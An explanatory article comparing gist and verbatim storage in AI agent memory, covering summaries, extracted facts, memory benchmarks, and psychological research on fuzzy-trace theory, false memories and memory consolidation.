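# Gist and verbatim storage in AI agent memory, and their effects on long-term reliability

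## What are gist and verbatim storage in an AI agent?

Gist storage and verbatim storage are two ways of recording what an AI agent has read and done. A verbatim store holds the original text of messages, tool results and actions. A gist store holds text that a language model has written in place of the original, such as a summary, a set of facts or a general lesson. Both words come from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store the exact form of an experience separately from its meaning. An agent that works for weeks encounters far more text than its model can read at once, so its later behaviour depends on which text is kept and in what form.

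### The agent and its context window

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model reads some text and writes a reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool (such as searching the web, opening a file or buying a ticket), ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all of the text again. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change during this process, so the growing text is the only link between one pass and the next.

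The context window is the most text a model can read at one time, including its own reply. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows*, instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool results, images and the model's written reasoning all take up room. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. Tool results can fill that space quickly. In *Context engineering* (2026), Isabella He of Anthropic built a research agent that had to compare eight synthetic review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The first five together exceed 200,000 tokens. A million-token window could hold all eight three times over, but some agents run for much longer. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes agents that work for days on one engineering problem and coordinate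 hundreds of subagents. Such runs can fill any window now available.

Models also recall less accurately from a fuller window, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the architecture and partly to training data in which short texts outnumber long ones. In the architecture, every token can attend to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs. *LongMemEval* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, tested GPT-4o on questions about past chats. The model answered 87.0% correctly when it read only the relevant sessions, and 60.6% when it read the full history of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the current Claude documentation still lists the effect.

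For both reasons, the software around a model removes text from the context window as the work goes on. It may cut the oldest messages or apply compaction, which replaces the working context with a shorter version, usually a summary. The agent's memory determines whether the removed text still exists and whether the agent can retrieve it.

### Write, store, retrieve, use

In an invented example, a user talks to a travel assistant over several weeks about a spring trip to Lyon. She gives the assistant a booking reference, a refund deadline, a rule ("trains only, never flights") and the reason for the rule. She plans a side trip to Turin and later cancels it. She also makes small talk.

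In *Data Management for Agentic Memory*, Li, Tian and Zhou, who teach the subject to database researchers, treat memory as a set of operations on a store $M$. At step $t$ the system has a conversation $c_t$ and a trajectory $\tau_t$, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Writing produces new entries and adds them to the store:

$$\Delta_t = W(M_t, c_t, \tau_t), \qquad M'_t = M_t \oplus \Delta_t$$

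In a verbatim store $W$ copies its input unchanged, while in a gist store it calls a language model to select and rephrase content. Maintenance operations $g$ may later merge, revise or delete entries, $M^{(s+1)} = g_s(M^{(s)})$. One such operation should run when Turin is cancelled. Retrieval takes a query $q_t$ and returns a small set of entries, $R_t = R(M_t, q_t)$. The model then reads $R_t$ alongside the user's request and answers or acts.

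Suppose the user asks, "Can I still get my money back?" One common search method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This method would probably find her message about refunds. A keyword method such as BM25 could miss it, because "money back" and "refund" share no words. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), Yuan, Su and Yao compared these two methods with a third that pools their results and has a language model pick the best five.

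A wrong answer can come from any of the four steps, and the final score does not show which. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, both of which kept lists of facts about the user. On 97 questions about short histories, GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it read the whole history. ChatGPT with the same model scored 58%, and Coze scored 33%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, which is a fault in maintenance. Coze often failed to record what users mentioned only indirectly, which is a fault in writing. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by checking whether the retrieved entries were relevant and whether they improved the answer. However, their category of retrieval failure also includes details that were never stored, so it doesn't separate search errors from writing errors.

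### From the full log to the lesson

The form of storage closest to the source is a full log of every message, tool call and result, in order. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a system that appends the whole history to a plain-text file while the model summarises its working context as usual. If the summary lacks a detail the model needs, the model searches the file with grep, a standard tool for finding strings of text.

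Verbatim chunks are pieces of the original text that a search can return individually. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) cuts the text every 512 characters, with a 100-character overlap. Yuan and colleagues cut every three turns and keep speaker names and timestamps. Chunking uses no model and keeps all the wording, but a badly placed cut can separate an answer such as "never" from its question.

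Near-verbatim propositions come next in the range. They restate what someone said in almost the same words and record the turn it came from. According to An, Zhou and Han's system EMem belongs here because its units are designed to avoid compression.

Extracted facts go further toward gist. Yuan and colleagues follow the design of Mem0, a widely used memory system in which a model reads each session and lists short, self-contained statements, such as "Alice adopted a golden retriever named Max in March". A second call compares each new fact with similar old ones and adds it, updates an old entry or does nothing. Their prompt includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". Other designs mix the two approaches. An's extractor attaches a short quotation from the source to every fact, which moves it partway back toward verbatim storage.

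A session summary compresses a whole conversation into a paragraph. Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to cover events, plans, preferences and dates and to omit no details, but a paragraph much shorter than the conversation can't include every detail.

Lessons are the furthest from a verbatim record. A lesson is a short general rule that a model writes from one or more trajectories for use on later tasks, and it may preserve nothing from any single event. After many bookings, the travel assistant might hold the rule "check the refund terms before changing a ticket". *ContextRender* (2026) cites Agentic Context Engineering, which builds playbooks of such guidance. Li and colleagues include in the same category tested programs that an agent keeps as reusable skills, and add that each procedure should come with the conditions under which it applies.

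The table shows the invented conversation in three of these forms.

| Item | Raw text | Extracted fact | Session summary | What the short forms lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking reference, week 1 | "Booked! It's QX7-41B, under Okafor, my maiden name." | Booking reference: QX7-41B | She has booked her train to Lyon. | Fact: the name on the booking. Summary: the name and the code. |
| Refund deadline, week 1 | "Full refund until 6 pm on 14 March, then only half." | Refund deadline: 14 March | Her ticket is refundable until mid-March. | Fact: the hour, and the half refund afterwards. Summary: the exact day as well. |
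| Rule, week 2 | "Trains only, never flights." | Prefers trains to flights | She likes to travel by rail. | Both: the prohibition. |
| Reason, week 2 | "Since my ear operation I can't take pressure changes." | Had an ear operation | She mentioned a health problem. | Fact: the link to air pressure, and so to flying. Summary: the ear as well. |
| Cancelled plan, weeks 2 and 4 | "Add two nights in Turin." Later: "Forget Turin." | Plans two nights in Turin | Week 2: she is adding Turin. Week 4: she has simplified her route. | Fact: the cancellation, if the update fails. Summary: which stop she dropped. |
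| Small talk, week 3 | "It's pouring and the dog won't go out." | Has a dog | No mention | Fact: the weather. Summary: the dog, which matters only if she later needs a hotel that takes pets. |

A better prompt would avoid some of these losses. For example, the extractor could write "travels only by train, never by plane", which is about as short and keeps the whole rule. Storing the raw text preserves every word, but it takes up the most space and relies on the search to find every relevant message. The plan for Turin and its cancellation are two weeks apart, so a search that returns only the earlier message would give the model an accurate quotation that wrongly implies the plan still stands.

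### Deciding before or after the question arrives

Every memory system has to select, since the window is finite. Systems differ in when they do it. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) states the ideal as a function of two things, the request $q$ and the history $H$:

$$c^* \leftarrow \mathrm{Memory}(q, H)$$

Here $c^*$ is the context that the agent should receive, which is the smallest one that allows its best performance. A system that summarises or extracts information when storing it has to approximate $c^*$ without $q$, so it must predict which details will matter. A system that keeps the history can build the context to fit $q$ after $q$ arrives.

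Search mistakes are easier to fix than extraction mistakes. If a search over the full log returns the wrong passage, the agent can search again with other words. But if an extractor dropped the name Okafor in week 1, no query in week 5 will bring it back. *ContextRender* makes the same point about any reduced history whose originals are gone. Anthropic warns that the importance of some details in a long task becomes clear only later. The name on a booking is an example, since nobody needs it until the ticket office asks for it.

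Anthropic notes that exploring data when a request arrives is slower than retrieving something prepared in advance, and that an agent without good search tools can waste its context window on dead ends. Prepared facts also suit some questions better. Answering "How many trips did I plan this year?" requires small pieces of information from many sessions, which a uniform list of facts puts in one place.

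### Omission and distortion

A memory can fail by omission, when information is missing, or by distortion, when the information it holds is wrong. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, counts the two separately when user information changes. For $N_{\text{target}}$ changes that a system ought to record, it computes

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \quad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \quad \text{omission rate} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{target}}}$$

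If a system records six of ten changes correctly, its accuracy is 60% whether it omits the other four or records them wrongly. Omitting them gives an omission rate of 40%, and recording them wrongly gives a hallucination rate of 40%. The difference matters to the traveller because an assistant with no refund deadline in memory can ask her or check the ticket, while one with the wrong date has no obvious reason to check. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, reports that agents treat stored content as accurate without validating it.

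Omission often causes distortion. If a system fails to record that Turin was cancelled, the old plan stays in the store as if it were still current. Dropping a single word can also distort a memory. An gives the example of a programmer who writes "Please use type hints everywhere" early in a long session. A summary records this as a preference for type hints, losing both the word "everywhere" and the fact that it was an instruction. "Never flights" could be weakened in the same way.

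### The parts of long-term reliability

Long-term reliability here means five things that a tester can measure separately:

- Correct recall: the share of questions about the past that the agent answers correctly.
- Stability: how little performance falls as the memory grows from a few sessions to hundreds.
- Regression: the share of tasks that the agent solves without memory but fails with it. Yuan and colleagues run a close relative of this test when they answer each question with and without retrieved entries and count the cases where memory did harm.
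- Obedience to side constraints, the standing instructions about how to do a task. The test is whether the assistant books a flight in week 5, and reciting the rule on request does not settle that.
- Abstention: declining to answer when the memory does not contain the answer.

An agent can do well on one part and badly on another. For instance, an agent that answers every question with confidence may recall a great deal but never abstain.

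Much of the evidence on these points comes from two question-answering benchmarks. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long conversations between two simulated people, spread over up to 35 sessions. Some questions require a single fact. Others require combining several facts, reasoning about dates and the order of events, or using background knowledge. There are also adversarial questions, which the system should decline to answer.

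LongMemEval tests a chat assistant's memory of its user with 500 questions, each about facts found in a few sessions among many unrelated ones. The questions test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, tracking changed facts, and abstaining.

Neither LongMemEval nor LoCoMo checks whether an agent keeps to a rule while it acts. LongMemEval tests only answers, not actions such as making a booking. Some of its questions require adding up or comparing facts, so *Beyond Recall* (2026) slightly overstates its objection that every correct answer is a fact somebody said. Both benchmarks reveal few regressions, where memory makes an agent fail a question it could have answered without it, because few people or models could answer questions about a private conversation they hadn't seen. Both also give abstention thin coverage. LongMemEval has only 30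 abstention questions. LoCoMo has 446 adversarial questions, but papers commonly leave them out of their totals, as *ENGRAM* (2025) notes. *ContextFact* (2026) also leaves them out. As a result, LoCoMo scores are often based on 1,540 of its 1,986 questions.

The benchmarks are also limited by their size. The ten conversations in the released version of LoCoMo are each about 16,000 tokens long by one count and 26,000 by another. The standard LongMemEval setting, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens per question. A current model with a million-token window could read either in full without a memory system. Only the larger setting, LongMemEval-M, exceeds that window, with 500 sessions and around 1.5 million tokens.

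LoCoMo's scoring could make gist stores look better than they are, because it can accept vague answers, which summaries tend to produce even when their source held an exact one. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), published by the company penfieldlabs on its own blog, reported errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers. It also tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that usually does the marking, on deliberately wrong answers, and the model accepted 63% of them. The model caught wrong names and dates about nine times in ten, and most of the wrong answers it accepted were vague ones that hit the right topic but missed every detail. An found 95% agreement between the same model and human judges on 100 real answers, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary use.

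## How do people store exact details and meaning?

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed fuzzy-trace theory in the 1990s to explain both memory and reasoning. In this theory, the verbatim trace of an experience holds its surface form, such as the exact words, numbers or picture, and the gist trace holds its meaning. A person starts with both traces but loses the exact wording sooner.

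### Two traces of one event

In *A new intuitionism*, Reyna (2012) treats the independence of verbatim and gist traces as central to the theory. People form both in parallel and can later recall or forget either one without the other. For example, a traveller who reads that she can have a full refund until 6 pm on 14 March may store those words along with several gists: she can still cancel, the deadline is in mid-March, and the railway is being generous. Reyna calls such a set a hierarchy of gist, which ranges from the meaning of single words to inferences that draw on knowledge of the world.

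Earlier psychologists of language also distinguished wording from meaning, but they assumed that people extract the meaning from the remembered wording and then discard the wording. Reyna calls this a popular misconception. Agents do produce summaries this way, but if Reyna and Brainerd are right, a human gist trace is not a degraded verbatim trace and can be strong even when the verbatim trace is weak or missing.

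Some of the evidence comes from cases where people store one trace without the other. If an experimenter flashes the word "doctor" too briefly for anyone to remember seeing it, people still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards, so they have taken in some meaning without the wording. With nonsense syllables, people can learn the form but have no meaning to store, and their mistaken recognition of similar syllables doesn't last the way meaning-based mistakes do. The "doctor" result is weaker evidence, because a simple link between two words that often occur together could also produce it. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, note that this kind of priming occurs both for words that are used together and for words that share features.

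Reyna and Kiernan ran a more direct test in the 1990s. People read sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". Later they had to accept only sentences they had read, but the test also included inferences that were true but that they had not read, such as "The bird is under the table". For each person and problem, Reyna and Kiernan checked whether accepting the original sentence was correlated with accepting the inference. If people derive gist from wording, the two should be correlated.

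Shortly after reading, they did not. Whether someone accepted the original gave no information about whether they would accept the inference:

$$P(\text{accept inference} \mid \text{accept original}) = P(\text{accept inference})$$

After a week, the two answers became positively related because people were using gist to judge both sentences. When the experimenters repeated the original sentences and tested people promptly, the relation became negative because those who remembered the wording used it both to accept the original sentence and to reject the inference. All three patterns appeared with the same sentences, under conditions the theory had specified in advance.

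A review of more than a dozen experiments by different investigators also found no relation between the two kinds of memory. Reyna would cite these replications against the objection that the early result shows only the point where a relation crosses zero between negative and positive, and not true independence. The relation is unlikely to have been at zero by chance in so many experiments.

### False memories that fit the meaning

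Verbatim and gist traces both support true memories, but they have opposite effects on false ones. Someone who studied a list containing "pine", "oak" and "willow" can recognise "pine" from its verbatim trace or from the gist "I read the names of some trees". If the person is then shown "maple", which was not on the list, the gist makes it seem familiar, while a verbatim trace of the words they did read lets them reject it. Fuzzy-trace theorists call this "recollection rejection".

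Researchers usually demonstrate such errors with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) word-list experiment. James Deese devised the procedure in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, people studied lists of 12 words, all associated with one word that the list left out. For example, one list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". When people recalled each list immediately afterwards, they produced the missing word 40% of the time.

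Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022) report in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* that, across many later studies, false recall usually runs at about 50% and false recognition approaches 80%. The rates depend heavily on the word list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, and some misled 60% or more of their subjects while others misled far fewer. Coane and colleagues report that warning people about the trick beforehand reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

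Nobody can have a verbatim trace of a word that was never shown. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people who "remember" such a word are relying on the gist of the whole list, which the missing word captures better than any other. Many of them report more than vague familiarity. Experimenters often ask whether a person "remembers" the moment a word appeared or merely "knows" that it did. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites earlier word-list results in which people accepted 81% of the missing words, and a figure of 58% for "remember" judgments. This vivid but false experience of having seen or heard an item is called phantom recollection, and the theory attributes it to an especially strong gist trace.

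This account makes the odd prediction that children will sometimes make fewer errors of this kind than adults, because memory for meaning matures more slowly than memory for form. Experimenters have confirmed this many times.

### Measuring each trace

When someone says they saw a word, the answer may come from a verbatim trace, a gist trace or a guess. Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin introduced conjoint recognition in 1999 to separate these sources. *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm* (Stahl and Klauer, 2008) describes the procedure. Everyone studies the same list, which might include "sofa". They then see three kinds of test word: old ones ("sofa"), new ones related to an old one ("couch") and new unrelated ones ("river"). Three groups get different instructions. Group V must accept only old words, group G only related new words, and group VG both.

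Suppose that a person sees "sofa" and retrieves its verbatim trace. She will accept it in groups V and VG but reject it in group G. If she retrieves only the gist, she will accept it in all three groups. The same memory therefore produces different answers under different instructions, and the acceptance rates allow a researcher to work back to the memories. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the current equations. For old words, the probabilities of acceptance are

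$$\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{old},V} &= I + (1-I)(1-E)S_t + (1-I)(1-E)(1-S_t)\,b_V\\
p_{\text{old},G} &= (1-I)E + (1-I)(1-E)S_t + (1-I)(1-E)(1-S_t)\,b_G\\
p_{\text{old},VG} &= I + (1-I)E + (1-I)(1-E)S_t + (1-I)(1-E)(1-S_t)\,b_{VG}
\end{aligned}$$

For related new words they are

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{rel},V} &= (1-R)P + (1-R)(1-P)S_r + (1-R)(1-P)(1-S_r)\,b_V\\
p_{\text{rel},G} &= R + (1-R)(1-P)S_r + (1-R)(1-P)(1-S_r)\,b_G\\
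p_{\text{rel},VG} &= R + (1-R)P + (1-R)(1-P)S_r + (1-R)(1-P)(1-S_r)\,b_{VG}
\end{aligned}$$

Unrelated words match nothing in memory, so people accept them only by guessing:

$$p_{\text{new},V} = b_V, \qquad p_{\text{new},G} = b_G, \qquad p_{\text{new},VG} = b_{VG}$$

Every parameter is a probability:

- $I$ (identity): an old word brings back its own verbatim trace.
- $E$ (erroneous recollection rejection): failing that, an old word brings back the verbatim trace of a different, related old word, and the person wrongly concludes that the test word is new.
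- $S_t$ (semantic familiarity, old words): failing both, an old word brings back a gist trace and feels familiar.
- $R$ (recollection rejection): a related new word brings back the verbatim trace of the old word it resembles.
- $P$ (phantom recollection): failing that, a related new word brings back a gist trace so strong that the person seems to recall seeing the word.
- $S_r$ (semantic familiarity, related words): failing both, a related new word brings back a weaker gist trace and feels familiar.
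- $b_V$, $b_G$ and $b_{VG}$ (bias): a person with no relevant memory accepts the word anyway, under each of the three instructions.

Estimating the model's nine unknowns takes all nine acceptance rates, leaving none to test the model. Researchers therefore usually assume $b_G = b_{VG}$, which reduces the unknowns to eight and leaves one rate for the test.

Here is a case with invented numbers. A person in group V sees "couch" soon after studying "sofa". Let $R = 0.5$, $P = 0.2$, $S_r = 0.5$ and $b_V = 0.1$. Her chance of wrongly accepting "couch" is

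$$p_{\text{rel},V} = (0.5)(0.2) + (0.5)(0.8)(0.5) + (0.5)(0.8)(0.5)(0.1) = 0.32$$

Phantom recollection contributes 0.10, familiarity 0.20 and guessing 0.02. If $R$ drops to 0.1 over time and everything else stays constant, the sum rises from 0.32 to $0.18 + 0.36 + 0.036 \approx 0.58$. Her gist memory has not changed, but she is far more likely to make the error because she can seldom recall "sofa" to correct herself. If $I$ for "sofa" itself also falls from 0.6 to 0.2, with $E = 0.05$ and $S_t = 0.5$, her chance of correctly accepting it falls from 0.81 to 0.62. The gap between her chances of accepting the true word and the false one shrinks from 49 percentage points to 4.

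The procedure's equations assume that a person with only a gist trace says yes under all three instructions, but Stahl and Klauer point out that the original evidence for this was indirect. They also found that the instruction to accept only related new words confused a few of their college students. In their own version, a single group judges whether each word is old, related or new. The model estimates verbatim retrieval for old and related words ($V_t$ and $V_r$), gist retrieval for each ($G_t$ and $G_r$), and two guessing parameters. A person with no memory of the word guesses that it is old or related with probability $b$, and anyone who can't tell old from related chooses "old" with probability $a$.

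Both versions provide evidence on whether the traces are separate. Liu and Brainerd reproduce a factor analysis of 478 data sets from the full model, which grouped parameters that rise and fall together. The verbatim parameters $I$ and $R$ fell into one group and the familiarity parameters $S_t$ and $S_r$ into another. Results from the simplified model, across 176 experimental conditions, were less clear-cut. Its two gist parameters were correlated (0.71), and verbatim and gist retrieval of old words were almost unrelated (−0.08). But $V_t$ correlated more strongly with the guessing parameter $a$ (−0.71) than with the other verbatim parameter (0.34).

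Experiments that change one trace and leave the other alone are more persuasive, since they don't depend on how measures cluster. Liu and Brainerd compared lists with a strong common theme and lists with a weak one. $G_t$ averaged 0.58 for strong themes and 0.30 for weak ones, while $V_t$ was nearly the same (0.65 and 0.64). Adults over 59 had a lower $V_t$ than adults of 18 to 35 (0.43 against 0.57), but their $G_t$ was no lower (0.55 against 0.53). If gist were only what remains of the wording, older adults' poorer memory for wording should have weakened their gist memory too. The separation isn't complete, however, since adding more examples of each category lowered both verbatim parameters in one experiment with pictures.

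Phantom recollection ($P$) is defined as reflecting a strong gist trace, so it should vary with the other gist parameters, but in the 478 data sets it grouped with $E$ instead. According to *Representation of shared surface information and false memory* (Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński, 2023), Brainerd and colleagues have since considered a third kind of trace for contextual details that many studied items share, such as a colour.

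### How fast wording and meaning fade

Research on how people forget wording is older than fuzzy-trace theory. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and tested them on one sentence. After about 80 more syllables of speech, they had trouble noticing changes to only the sentence's form, but they still noticed changes to its meaning. Walter Kintsch and colleagues (1990) tested readers over four days and distinguished three levels of memory: the wording, the stated content, and the situation the text describes, which readers fill in from their own knowledge. Memory for the wording disappeared, memory for the stated content weakened, and memory for the situation held up best. In fuzzy-trace theory, the stated content and the situation are both gist, at different levels of the hierarchy.

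Liu and Brainerd give averages from the simplified model for tests at three delays: short (up to 30 seconds), medium (up to five minutes) and long (at least 12 hours). The medium delay appears twice because one set of experiments compared it with a short delay and another with a long one.

| Comparison | Delay | Conditions | $V_t$ | $V_r$ | $G_t$ | $G_r$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
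| Short and medium | Short | 4 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Short and medium | Medium | 8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Medium and long | Medium | 2 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Medium and long | Long | 2 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Verbatim retrieval of old words falls by about 40% with each step up in delay. Gist retrieval also falls, by 18% to 29%, so the common summary that wording fades and meaning stays is too strong. The long-delay figures come from only two conditions, and the long delay probably included a night's sleep, which has its own effects.

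The simplified model's equations show what these losses do to a person's answers. The probabilities of calling an old word and a related new word "old" are

$$\begin{aligned}
p(\text{“old”} \mid \text{old}) &= V_t + (1-V_t)G_t\,a + (1-V_t)(1-G_t)\,b\,a\\
p(\text{“old”} \mid \text{related}) &= (1-V_r)G_r\,a + (1-V_r)(1-G_r)\,b\,a
\end{aligned}$$

When calculated from the averages for short and long delays, correct "old" answers fall from about 82% to 48%, while false ones stay near 30%. This roughly matches the theory's prediction that true memories fade and false ones persist, but gist only partly explains why the false ones persist. Gist accounts for 28 percentage points of the false answers after short delays and 18 after long ones, while guessing rises from 2 points to 12. The calculation is rough because it mixes averages from different experiments.

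In most direct tests, false memories last. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with five- and eight-year-olds, and the results fit the prediction that false memories can outlast true ones. In adults, false memories from word-list tests persist for weeks or months, although Coane and colleagues mention one study with contrary results.

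Reyna concludes that, other things being equal, a witness whose statements are true will be less consistent across interviews than one whose statements are false but fit the gist of the event, which is a problem for courts. In an interview soon after the event, true statements are based on verbatim traces and false but fitting ones on gist. By a much later interview only gist remains, so only the true statements have a different basis than before.

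### Rival explanations of false memory

Activation-monitoring theory explains the word-list errors without a gist trace. It treats words in long-term memory as points in a network, with stronger links between words that people closely associate. When a person hears "bed", "rest" and "awake", each word sends activation along its link to "sleep". At the test, "sleep" is highly active, and the person has to judge whether she heard it or only thought of it. Errors occur when this monitoring fails.

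The monitoring half comes from the source monitoring framework, a broader theory of how people decide where a memory came from. According to this framework, memories carry no label for their origin, so people infer it from qualities such as the amount of sensory detail. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a person who mistakes a police officer's suggestion for something she saw. People are more likely to make this mistake when the suggestion is plausible. *False memories in forensic psychology* notes that people reject a suggested detail when it is too blatant to fit their recollection of the event.

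Unlike fuzzy-trace theory, neither rival needs a separate, durable record of meaning. If activation causes the errors, they should depend on how strongly the list words are linked to the missing one. There is good evidence for this. According to Coane and colleagues, nothing predicts false recall better than the strength of those links, and only one other factor predicts false recognition better. A gist explanation predicts that errors depend on how well the words share a theme, and lists with a more coherent theme do produce more of them. But words with a common theme are usually associates as well, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Early studies found more errors with lists of associates than with lists of category members, but the associates also had stronger links to the missing word. The difference disappeared in one study that matched the strength of the links, although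 its lists of associates still contained some category members.

Presenting words very quickly doesn't help distinguish between the theories either. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, people falsely recognised related words even when each list word had appeared for only 20 milliseconds. This can be explained as automatic spreading under activation theory or as gist without a verbatim trace under fuzzy-trace theory.

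Reyna's main argument against the association theories is that false memories persist. She cites experiments that ruled out activation, during either study or the test, as the explanation. She adds that a theory of learned pairings can't predict how people apply what they learned to quite new cases, and that its defenders can explain almost anything once they have seen the result. That last complaint has some force, but fuzzy-trace theorists have also revised their own model, adding $E$ and $P$ to the original version of conjoint recognition.

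Her theory has more trouble explaining memory for meaningless material. Nieznański and colleagues showed people abstract shapes, chosen not to resemble animals or objects, and found that the gist parameter contributed to false recognition of similar shapes. If gist is meaning, shapes without meaning should not have produced this effect. The researchers suggest that gist may also include patterns of appearance, or that people store a separate contextual trace. Global matching models do not have this problem, because they treat every item as a list of features. A test item feels familiar to the extent that its features overlap with those of everything in memory, whether or not the features mean anything.

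Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, accepts fuzzy-trace theory's account of semantic errors but finds the theory less useful for misinformation, where someone reports a detail they were told about after the event. Source monitoring explains such cases naturally. Fuzzy-trace theorists can answer that the suggestion is itself an event and leaves a verbatim trace, which then supports the false report. On this view, exact memory can cause errors as well as prevent them. Coane and colleagues conclude that none of the theories readily accounts for all the results.

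### Reasoning from the simplest gist

Reyna (2004) says that fuzzy-trace theory grew out of studies of many tasks, which found that how well people reasoned about a problem was independent of how well they remembered its facts. Her explanation is that adults store both gist and verbatim traces but prefer to reason from gist, starting with the simplest gist that might be enough. They begin with categories, such as some or none. If that doesn't separate the options, they move on to order, such as more or less, and then to finer detail. A traveller choosing between a refundable and a non-refundable ticket needs only the category. If both are refundable, she may need to know which has the later refund deadline. To work out half the fare, she needs the exact price.

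The best-known tests use a decision about a disease that threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none. Another describes the same outcomes as deaths, with a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance that all 600 die and a 1/3 chance that nobody does. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. According to prospect theory, the leading account of such framing effects, people switch because of how they perceive numbers, with each additional life or dollar counting for less than the one before.

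Reyna and Brainerd predicted that the numbers would hardly matter. In gist form, the first version is a choice between saving some people and a gamble that saves some or none, so the certain option looks better. The second version is a choice between some people dying and a gamble in which some or none die, so the gamble looks better. The effect grew when the experimenters replaced the numbers with vague words such as "some". It nearly vanished when they kept the numbers but moved the "none" outcome into the background information, so that people compared 200 saved with a 1/3 chance of 600 saved. It grew again when they emphasised the "none" outcome. A dislike of ambiguity doesn't explain these results. With the vague wording, people sometimes preferred the ambiguous option, and their preferences stayed strong even when both options were ambiguous. In the versions that only shifted the emphasis,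 the introduction supplied whatever the options left out.

In other problems, relying on gist improves the answers. Brainerd and Reyna (1995) used problems whose quantities suggested a wrong answer but whose qualitative gist supported the right one. People reasoned better when the numbers and other background information were taken away, so that their verbatim memory of them faded. People most inclined to focus on superficial details improved the most, and across the range of scores, those who remembered the numbers less well tended to reason better.

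Relying on gist helps only when the gist supports the right answer. In the disease problem, gist leads people to reverse their choice when only the description has changed. Reyna also describes a study in which Markovits and Dumas gave children two kinds of logic problem. If Paul is taller than Harry and Harry is taller than Sam, then Paul is taller than Sam, and young children generally get this right. If Paul is a friend of Harry and Harry is a friend of Sam, Paul and Sam may or may not be friends. Young children get that right too, but older children, who know more about how friendships work, are more likely to conclude that Paul and Sam are friends.

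## How do human memories change with time, sleep and retelling?

Human memories lose some details over time, and sleep, learning related things and retelling the story reshape what remains. The gradual process that stabilises and reshapes memories is called consolidation. Researchers disagree about whether consolidation moves a memory largely intact from one part of the brain to another or makes it more general.

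### A fast store and a slow one

Much of the evidence for consolidation comes from damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgeon had removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides. HM could barely form memories of new events and had lost many from the period before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases, memory loss reaches back 15 years or more before the damage.

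*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) cites three experiments in which animals without a hippocampus remembered older events better than recent ones. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. This would not happen if the brain simply made two copies of each memory, one in the hippocampus that faded quickly and one elsewhere that faded slowly. The animals would then remember recent events better, because the surviving copy would have had less time to fade. The copy outside the hippocampus must therefore grow stronger while the hippocampus is still working.

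Their theory, complementary learning systems, explains this growth in five steps:

1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and most reasoning.
2. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version of the pattern. It uses few neurons, each of which responds to a particular combination of elements, so two similar events have little overlap.
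3. The same experience changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly.
4. Later, a reminder or a quiet period such as sleep reactivates the hippocampal pattern, which recreates the original activity in the neocortex. Each of these replays changes the connections there a little more.
5. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

In this theory, the neocortex learns slowly because fast learning would damage what it already knows. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a small artificial neural network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals. The network represented similar things with similar patterns, which let it generalise. They then taught it a single fact about the sparrow, that it is a bird, while continuing to train it on the older facts. The network also answered other questions about the sparrow correctly wherever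 its knowledge of robins and canaries agreed.

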